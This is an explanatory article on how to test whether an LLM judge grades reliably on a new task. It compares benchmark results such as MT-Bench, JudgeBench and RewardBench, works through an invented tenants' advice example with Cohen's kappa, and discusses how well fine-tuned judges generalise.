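# Testing whether an LLM evaluator is reliable on a new, user-defined task

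## What an LLM evaluator is and what reliability on a new task means

An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a large language model that grades the output of other models. A developer writes a prompt saying what to look for and adds the text to be graded, and the judge returns a verdict, which can be a number, a choice between two texts, or a yes or no. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, and companies use them to monitor products already in service. The evidence that judges grade well comes mostly from a handful of public datasets in which people or an answer key have determined which outputs are good. But most people who set up a judge want it to grade their own system's (the generator's) answers to their own users' questions, on a quality they have defined themselves (the criterion). No public dataset contains this target task. It is an open question how well a judge's performance on public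 datasets predicts its performance on the target task, but developers can partly answer it by testing the judge themselves.

### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents evaluation as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The verdict therefore depends on the context as well as the model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) adds the sampling settings, the code that extracts a verdict from the model's text, and any rule for combining several votes. A judge is thus a model with a particular prompt and particular settings, and the same model with a new prompt is a new judge. The claim "GPT-4.1 is a good judge" is incomplete because it names only the model.

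In the simplest format, the judge sees one output and returns a score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two formats. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparisons pick up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Either format can include a reference answer, which matters a good deal when the judge might not know the right answer. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions in the same paper, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the answers.

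A third format breaks quality into separate statements and puts each to the judge as a yes-or-no question. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results, is a large example. It used 41,180 criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, some describing content an answer should include and others content it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request. Smaller questions can still be hard to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise in such verdicts on research reports and coding work, even from advanced models. It also finds that putting several rubric items into one request saves effort but loses some accuracy.

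### Why judges replaced human graders

A short program can grade answers to a question with one right answer, but it can't grade a summary or a piece of advice, because good answers differ too much in wording. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so they penalise a good answer that is worded differently. Human graders can recognise such answers, but they are slow and expensive. LLM judges offered a faster, cheaper alternative, and they looked reliable early on, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

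The use of LLM judges in research grew quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used a judge before 2023; in 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which looks at long-form text, reports that half of the papers annotated by hand for the study used judges, and a fifth of those applied the judge to qualities that no person had rated. Those judges may have been reliable, but there were no human ratings of those qualities to check them against.

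### Three public benchmarks

A judge benchmark is a public set of outputs with trusted labels, and a judge's score on it is usually the share of those labels it reproduces. Three such benchmarks come up often, and their labels mean different things.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 80 two-turn questions in areas such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Each label records which of two answers an educated person liked better.

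RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a "chosen" with a "rejected" answer to each prompt, across chat, safety and reasoning. Its authors built it for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, but researchers test judges on it too. The labels mostly follow from how each pair came about: correct code against the same code with a bug, a refusal against harmful text, a strong model's reply against a weak one's. (The successor from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, uses newly collected human prompts and is a good deal harder.)

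*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) labels responses by correctness rather than preference, using answer keys and automatic checkers. The researchers took hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, sampled several GPT-4o responses to each, and kept 350 pairs in which one response was right and the other wrong. Because the same model wrote both responses, their style offers few clues about which is right.

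### The same verdict and the right verdict

People use "reliable" for two properties of a judge, and a judge can have one without the other. A judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict each time it sees the same output, and valid if its verdict reflects the quality the user set out to grade. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability, in the narrow sense of consistency, and systematic error is a problem of validity. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random error but not systematic error.

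Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no labels. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) runs the judge five times on every response and criterion under the same configuration. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340. The raters correlated with one another at 0.967, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain the judges' low correlations. The more consistent judge also scored answers 23 points too high on average. Both judges are old models with seven or eight billion parameters, and I would not expect a current one to do so badly.

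Stronger judges can also be consistent without being valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured the answer in one particular position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

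A judge can also give consistent verdicts because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on two kinds of edits to scientific claims. Some edits left the correct verdict unchanged, while others made the claim overreach its evidence and so called for a different verdict. Human annotators decided which kind each edit was. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the first kind of edit, but changed it after only 31.9% of the second.

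Chen and colleagues also borrow a point from testing theory, that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores rather than to the instrument itself. We therefore can't say whether a judge is valid until we know which outputs it will grade, on what criterion, and what people will conclude from the grades. In the broad sense most users have in mind, a judge is reliable on a new task if its verdicts on that task are right often enough for the user's purpose.

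### A worked example

A tenants' advice service, invented for this example along with its numbers, has a chatbot on its website. The service wants a judge to grade the chatbot's answers on one criterion: an answer must name the next step and its deadline, and must not invent a legal right. An answer that tells a tenant with an eviction notice to "get in touch with the court soon" fails, however kind and fluent it is, because it gives no deadline.

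Caseworkers at the service read 200 answers and label 150 good and 50 bad. The service tests its judge against these reference labels by having it grade the same 200 answers.

| | Caseworkers: good | Caseworkers: bad | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge passes | 141 | 30 | 171 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which judge and caseworkers agree:

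(141 + 20) / 200 = 161 / 200 = 80.5%

A judge that passes every answer without reading it would be right about all 150 good answers and wrong about all 50 bad ones, for an accuracy of 150 / 200 = 75%. The real judge's accuracy of 80.5% is only 5.5 points higher.

Splitting the answers by their reference label shows where the errors are. The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate is the share of bad answers that it fails:

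True positive rate = 141 / 150 = 94%

True negative rate = 20 / 50 = 40%

So the judge rarely objects to a good answer, and it lets through three bad answers in every five.

Cohen's kappa puts the comparison with chance into a single number. Norman and colleagues give the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.805. For the chance term, suppose the judge had handed out its 171 passes and 29 fails at random. It would still agree with the caseworkers whenever a random pass landed on a good answer or a random fail on a bad one:

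Both say good: (171 / 200) × (150 / 200) = 0.855 × 0.75 = 0.64125

Both say bad: (29 / 200) × (50 / 200) = 0.145 × 0.25 = 0.03625

p_e = 0.64125 + 0.03625 = 0.6775

κ = (0.805 − 0.6775) / (1 − 0.6775) = 0.1275 / 0.3225 ≈ 0.40

The judge's observed agreement is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.75.

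Real LLM judges can also make errors this lopsided. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. It was wrong on only 4.72% of the items, but nearly all the errors were too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from the answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A lenient judge also inflates any pass rate calculated from its verdicts. The tenants' service would report that 85.5% of answers were good when its caseworkers found 75%, though it can correct for the difference if it knows the judge's error rates.

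### What changes between a benchmark and a target task

Suppose the service had skipped the caseworkers and chosen its judge by its score on a benchmark. The benchmark would differ from the service's own use in five ways: the inputs, the generator, the criterion, the people whose judgment counts, and the decision based on the score. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for documenting a judge. They cover much of this, including where the cases come from, whether anyone has validated the criteria in this context, who the evaluation is for, and what harm a wrong result could do.

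The most visible difference is in the inputs. Tenants write about rent arrears and eviction notices, often leaving out facts that matter, and MT-Bench's mix of roleplay and coding contains little like that. The best judge changes even between public datasets. Three different judges came first across the four datasets that Yang, Hou and Yang used.

Changing the generator can matter even when the questions stay the same, because some outputs are harder to tell apart than others. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. A benchmark full of easy contrasts will therefore overstate the reliability of a judge that will be used to compare two versions of one chatbot. The generator also sets the mix of good and bad outputs, which can change the judge's accuracy even if its behavior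 stays the same. If the invented judge still labels 94% of good answers and 40% of bad answers correctly, its accuracy is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 40% = 88.6% when 90% of the chatbot's answers are good, but only 67% when half of them are.

The criterion can also be new. No public benchmark has labels for "names the next step and its deadline", and even criteria with the same name can be defined differently. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues compared three papers that had judges rate the fluency of summaries from SummEval, a standard set of news summaries with human ratings. One paper used the original definition with irrelevant material added, one wrote its own, and one gave none. One judge can also be more lenient than another on some kinds of criterion and stricter on others. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular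 conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single correction could make their grades match. This is relevant to the study of Google's medical summaries, *Does the Citation Matter?*, which checked its grader against physicians on the general criteria, although about 85% of the criteria it went on to grade were conversation-specific.

It is easy to overlook whose labels count as right, because benchmarks tend to merge their raters into one score. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, which kept its two panels of raters separate. The same judge, scoring the same 1,600 summaries, had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the rest of the panel's. The experts' ratings predicted the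 crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. The panels also followed different procedures (the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores), so the cause of the gap is unclear, and the data don't show which panel was right. The tenants' service also has to choose whose labels to use, because caseworkers, housing lawyers and tenants might well disagree about whether "within 14 days" names a deadline if the answer doesn't specify when the 14 days begin.

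The last difference is the decision the judge's scores are used for. With its 40% true negative rate, the invented judge would be poor at screening answers, since 30 of the 50 bad ones would reach tenants. It might still show whether this month's chatbot is better than last month's, provided its errors affect both versions equally. If the service instead has the chatbot draft several answers and sends the one the judge scores highest, the judge must be able to compare answers to the same question. Zhu points to work showing that overall agreement with people can mispredict how well a judge does this. A judge may agree with people largely because it can tell which questions the chatbot handles well, and still be unable to pick the best of four answers to the same tenant.

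## How far benchmark scores carry over to other tasks

The easiest way for the tenants' advice service to choose a judge is to look up how often each model agrees with the labels on MT-Bench, JudgeBench or RewardBench, and pick the one with the highest score. That makes sense if a model that does well on one set of tasks also does well on others, which researchers can test by running the same judges on several benchmarks and comparing the results.

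### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues made the comparison on the three benchmarks above in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including repeat runs and runs with the two answers swapped. Every judge ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least. They also switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before they answer, so the same models might score differently in normal use.

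The table gives Cohen's kappa for ten of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
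| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 (19) | 0.325 (17) | 0.622 (20) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

Of the 21 judges, 11 moved at least four places in the rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Someone choosing by MT-Bench might have been content with Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked 5th there but 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench.

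Norman and colleagues give the largest of these shifts as 14 places in the abstract and 15 in the results, and their table of kappas supports 15. They also write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top three on every benchmark, but Opus is fourth on RewardBench, about 0.001 behind GPT-oss 120B. Leaving Claude Sonnet 4 out of the ranking removes both discrepancies, so they may have added that judge late without updating all of the text. Neither error affects the main finding.

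Sensitivity to answer order also differed between benchmarks. When Norman and colleagues swapped the two answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.8% and 2.2%, respectively. A user who had tested Llama only on MT-Bench would have underestimated how often answer order affects its verdicts on harder questions.

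### Why the ranks move so much

The judges' ranks change between benchmarks partly because some scores are so close together. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, with an average gap of less than 0.01 between one judge and the next, so a tiny change in agreement can move a judge several places. The kappas are more spread out on RewardBench (0.616 to 0.898) and JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875). Across OpenAI's successive models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changes on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457).

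The benchmarks also measure different things. MT-Bench's labels are preferences, while those of JudgeBench and RewardBench mostly reflect correctness or safety. The judge rankings that Norman and colleagues print give a rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of the others. The different labels probably explain some of this gap, though the judges' MT-Bench scores are also close together, which would lower the correlation anyway.

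Published agreement figures have another complication, which is the treatment of ties. Alongside kappa, Norman and colleagues report exact match, the share of comparisons on which the judge's verdict equals the human label. Exact match on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But the arithmetic doesn't work out. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.849. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper assumes because there are three possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie), kappa should be:

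(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

With chance agreement at one half it would be 0.70. The reported kappa is 0.511, so something else must be lowering it.

Ties are the likely reason for the gap between exact match and kappa. The exact-match figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, Gemini's kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all the comparisons, well below its 85% exact match. RewardBench has no ties, and there the correction for chance accounts for nearly the whole gap. An exact match of 0.956 implies a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported kappa is 0.898. A claim that a judge "agrees with people 85% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure counts ties. This matters a good deal to a developer comparing two versions of one chatbot, because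 many of those pairs will be close.

### Twenty datasets with human ratings

Three benchmarks cover only a small sample of the tasks people give LLM judges. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested many more in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They had 11 models judge the same items as the human raters in 20 datasets, on topics including grammar, toxicity, translation, dialogue and recipes. (Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench.) Where the original instructions to the human raters were available, they used them as the models' prompts.

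GPT-4o did best overall, but its agreement with people ranged from excellent to worse than chance. Its kappa was 0.84 for judging which of two answers follows an instruction, 0.72 for the factual consistency of summaries, 0.05 for a set of dialogue ratings called Topical Chat, and −0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations. Disagreement among the human raters explains only some of this variation. On Topical Chat, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a single rater's agreement with the pooled ratings at 0.58.

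Agreement also varied a lot within what looks like a single task. For ratings of English-to-German translations, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.63 on a dataset from 2020 and 0.22 on one from 2023. On the instruction-following data, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for the natural version and 0.58 for the adversarial version, which was designed to mislead judges. For Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.06. So a judge that does well on one translation or instruction-following dataset may not do well on another.

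No model was best at everything. Mixtral 8x22B followed the human ratings in SummEval more closely than GPT-4o did (0.54 against 0.35). The effect of the raters' expertise also varies. On graded ratings, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, but the judge in Narayanan's study of SummEval agreed far better with the experts.

These are 2024 models, and current ones would surely do better on many of the datasets. Some scores also understate the models' judgment, because the researchers substituted a random rating when a model refused to answer or gave an invalid response. This happened most on medical and safety questions. But refusals can't explain the gap between the two translation datasets, or most of the other variation.

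Newer studies still find that scores carry over poorly, even within one field. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on three datasets, where the task was to decide whether a request or a reply is safe. The judges' scores on one dataset were not significantly correlated with their scores on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the best on English requests that contained recent slang and events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. Some of these differences in rank must be noise, since the multilingual set averages fewer than 200 prompts per language. With only 13 judges, the study could also easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, results in Korean are a poor basis for choosing a judge for Japanese-speaking users.

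Among smaller models, how much accuracy drops from one domain to another depends on the model family. *SLMJury* (2026) tests 16 small models as judges of maths and of more general questions, and finds that accuracy on the general questions is about 10 points lower in some families and nearly 40 points lower in others. Checking answers against supplied documents also seems to be hard for many models of this kind. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tests open models and specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a public benchmark in which judges compare answers in this way, and finds most of them only slightly better than a coin flip. Many favoured the shorter answer, and they often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal even when the documents didn't contain the information. A judge with that preference would be a poor choice for the tenants' service,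 which doesn't want its chatbot to invent legal rights.

### A new domain: judging web pages

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested whether LLM judges could match human experts in web development, which text benchmarks don't cover. People with software engineering backgrounds compared two models' attempts at each request for a web page or small app, and either picked the better one or called a tie. The final benchmark has 654 pairs of attempts.

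The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched the expert label on 70.3% of pairs, while human evaluators doing the same comparison matched it on 84.6%. Most of the larger models scored between 65% and 70%, so extra capability seemed to help little. Ties account for some of the shortfall. They make up 109 of the 654 labels, so a judge that never declared a tie could score at most about 83%.

JudgeBench scores would have been a poor guide here, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead over GPT-4o on that benchmark did not show up on the web pages. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.603 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.309 for GPT-4o. On the web pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 65.8% of pairs and GPT-4o on 67.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

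When two experts labeled a sample of page pairs without a rubric, they agreed on 65% of them. They agreed on 92% when each request had its own rubric, which broke the request into small yes-or-no tests. The same kind of rubric barely helped the judges compare pairs, but it did help them score pages one at a time.

Li, Zheng and colleagues traced many of the judges' mistakes to two skills that are hardly needed for grading ordinary text: recognising that two different designs do the same job, and telling whether a feature works. In one case, the request was for a row where users could rate a "Demonstration". The page had a working row labelled "Presentation", and the judge marked the requirement as unmet. When judging whether features worked, GPT-4.1 read only the code. It recognised 90% of the working features, but 28% of those it declared working did not work. An AI agent that clicked through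 the live pages wrongly declared fewer features working, but it missed 30% of the working ones, often because it had trouble operating the page. A benchmark used to choose a judge may therefore not test all the abilities that the target task needs. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do somewhat better.

### When a benchmark's design hides what it measures

The benchmarks discussed so far have trusted labels, but some popular ones do not. Arena-Hard Auto, for example, ranks chatbots by having a judge compare their answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a baseline model. A sensible-looking ranking does not prove that the judge is good. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges on this benchmark followed their instructions.

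They gave four judges a rubric with five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and asked for a score on each one as well as an overall verdict. If a judge follows the rubric, its overall verdict should depend on the five scores. The researchers therefore fitted an equation that predicts the verdict from them:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the scores on the criteria, the β terms are the weights that fit the data best, and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them nonlinearly.

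The five scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning switched on and around 90% with it off. For most pairs of criteria, ranking the chatbots by one gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the other, with correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues take this to mean that the judges couldn't distinguish the criteria. It could also be that better chatbots write answers that are better in most respects, and we can't tell which explanation is right without human scores on each criterion.

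None of this is visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarize each chatbot's wins and losses in one number, as in chess. The five criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Some of the improvement is legitimate, since combining hundreds of noisy verdicts should give a steadier result than any one of them. But a steady ranking of chatbots is weak evidence that the judge can grade a single answer on a single criterion, which is what the tenants' service needs. The study covers one benchmark and four fairly weak judges, so we can infer little about current models from its percentages. However, its test is easy to repeat on a new judge and needs no human labels.

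Benchmarks with good labels can mislead too, if the evaluation code presents the examples badly. Norman and colleagues found that the standard loader for testing judges on RewardBench put the better answer first in every pair. That makes kappa 0 for every judge, because observed and chance agreement are equal when the correct label never changes. After they shuffled the positions, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

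### The case for transfer

Benchmark scores still carry some information about other tasks. In Norman and colleagues' results, the top four judges on JudgeBench (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) are all in the top eight on the other two benchmarks, and Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini are in the bottom five on all three.

The best evidence for transfer comes from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven judges on six benchmarks. It used a strict measure, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the better answer in both orders. The rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.87 and never fell below 0.71, so a judge that is strong by this measure on one benchmark is usually strong on another.

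One reason for caution is that the seven judges differ widely in ability, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes them easy to rank correctly. Most users are choosing among a few good judges, which are harder to rank. In Norman and colleagues' ranks, the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89 across all 21 judges, but only 0.26 among the ten best on JudgeBench.

Judges can also keep the same ranking across benchmarks while their accuracy falls. Li, Liu and colleagues tested seven judges on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, a version with misleading features added to the answers. The ranking was the same on both, but the share of pairs that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged correctly in both answer orders fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 86.8% to 71.4%. A user could have chosen the best judge for the harder pairs from the JudgeBench ranking, but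 could not have learned from it that most of the judges were no longer usable.

A judge that is accurate overall may still miss the particular error a user cares about. Li, Liu and colleagues built some pairs in which one answer lacked an essential condition, such as an exception or a time limit, but included one or two extra correct details. The other answer kept the condition but had a minor flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge on their hard test set overall, preferred the answer with the condition only 36.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the third weakest overall, did so 56.7% of the time. Five of the seven judges did worse than chance. There were only 30 such pairs, so the order of the judges is very uncertain. But the tenants' service most wants to catch answers that leave out a deadline, and a high overall score does not guarantee that a judge will notice the omission.

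### Using published scores to make a shortlist

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, conclude that users must test a judge against human judgments again for every new model, task or domain, because agreement with people varies for reasons that nobody fully understands. They note that this brings back the human evaluation work that judges were supposed to remove. Users can still avoid some of that work, because a few hundred labelled outputs can be enough to test a judge that will go on to grade many thousands. Labelling and testing still take time, so published scores can help by reducing the number of models to test.

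Two or more benchmarks are better than one for predicting performance on a new task. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. A benchmark that resembles the target task in language, subject and kind of error deserves more weight than a famous one that doesn't. The scores should also come from the settings the user intends to run. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that even large models fine-tuned for grading don't perform consistently well across benchmarks, so they need the same scrutiny.

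If the tenants' service had been choosing in spring 2026, it could have used Norman and colleagues' table to rule out the three judges near the bottom of every list and keep the four that were in the top eight on every list, regardless of their exact order. Price is a reasonable way to choose among models this close, and at the time Kimi K2.5 cost $0.60 per million input tokens, against $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Given the results on omissions, the service might also have kept one cheaper judge with a lower overall score. It would then have run all five on the 200 answers its caseworkers had labelled, and looked first at how many of the 50 bad answers each judge caught.

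## Judges trained for evaluation, outside their training data

Norman and colleagues compared mostly general-purpose models as judges. Another option is a fine-tuned judge, a model (usually small and open) trained further on examples of grading. Fine-tuned judges can match much larger models on benchmarks that resemble their training data. Whether they stay accurate on other tasks depends a good deal on how those tasks differ from that data.

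### How developers train a judge, and why people use one

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps for training a judge. First, developers collect questions, answers from several models, and a verdict on each answer or pair of answers. Next, they choose a prompt template, which determines whether the judge will score single answers or compare two. Finally, they train the model to reproduce the verdicts, often with an explanation. The verdicts may come from people, an answer key or a stronger model. A judge trained on a stronger model's verdicts learns to imitate that model, including its mistakes.

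For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) took 100,000 questions, paired answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair and explain its scores. This cost about $4,000. They trained models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on the results. JudgeLM writes its two scores before its explanation, so users can skip the explanation. Without it, the smallest version can compare 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

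Such a judge is fast and cheap to run. It can also run on the user's own machines, which helps with privacy. The tenants' advice service, for example, might not want to send letters about rent arrears to an outside company. A local judge also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model it hosts.

Fine-tuned judges also score well on data similar to what they were trained on. JudgeLM-33B agreed with the labels on 89% of its validation pairs, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5. Some of the benefit of training is that the judge learns to answer in the right format. Before training, Vicuna-13B, one of the models JudgeLM is built on, failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions.

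### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran four fine-tuned judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the first three sets and the correlation with the reference scores on the fourth. The figures in brackets for Prometheus come from having it score each answer separately and picking the answer with the higher score.

| Judge | Format in training | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
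|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairs | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairs | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Pairs and single answers | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | Single answers | 24.6 (54.2) | 29.0 (45.3) | 16.2 (47.8) | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | None | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

The largest drops came from a change of format. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but did very poorly when it had to compare two answers directly. Scoring each answer separately recovered much of the loss, though Prometheus still trailed GPT-4 by 9 to 31 points. Prometheus did as well on the part of its own test set that Huang and colleagues label out-of-domain (0.87) as on the rest, so a developer looking only at that result would have thought it generalized well.

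Auto-J, which was trained on both formats using human preference data, generalized better and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. GPT-4 was the best judge on all three pairwise tests, although it had an advantage on JudgeLM's test because the labels originally came from GPT-4.

The fine-tuned judges did even worse on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On its four adversarial sets, they picked the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

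The most worrying result for users with their own criterion is that tailoring the prompt to the criterion usually made little difference. Huang and colleagues had Auto-J and Prometheus judge factual accuracy, toxicity and safety, once with a prompt about that quality and once with the judge's original prompt. The specific prompt gave slightly lower accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, it raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the judges had lost the ability to understand instructions.

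They argue that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they report that DeBERTa, a model one twentieth the size of the smallest JudgeLM, nearly matched the larger models on three of the four test sets when trained on the same data. As a compromise, they suggest using GPT-4 for the half of the cases where the fine-tuned judge is least confident. This raised JudgeLM-7B's average accuracy on four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%.

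### Why the JudgeLM paper reached a different conclusion

Zhu and colleagues tested JudgeLM on several kinds of unfamiliar data and considered the results a success. JudgeLM-33B agreed with human labels on 75.2% of the pairs in PandaLM's test set, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. About half of these pairs belong to categories absent from JudgeLM's own benchmark, such as business and summarizing. JudgeLM-33B also checked answers to questions about images against a written reference answer, and agreed with people on 91.7% of them. GPT-4 agreed with people on 86.7% without examples in its prompt and 95.6% with seven.

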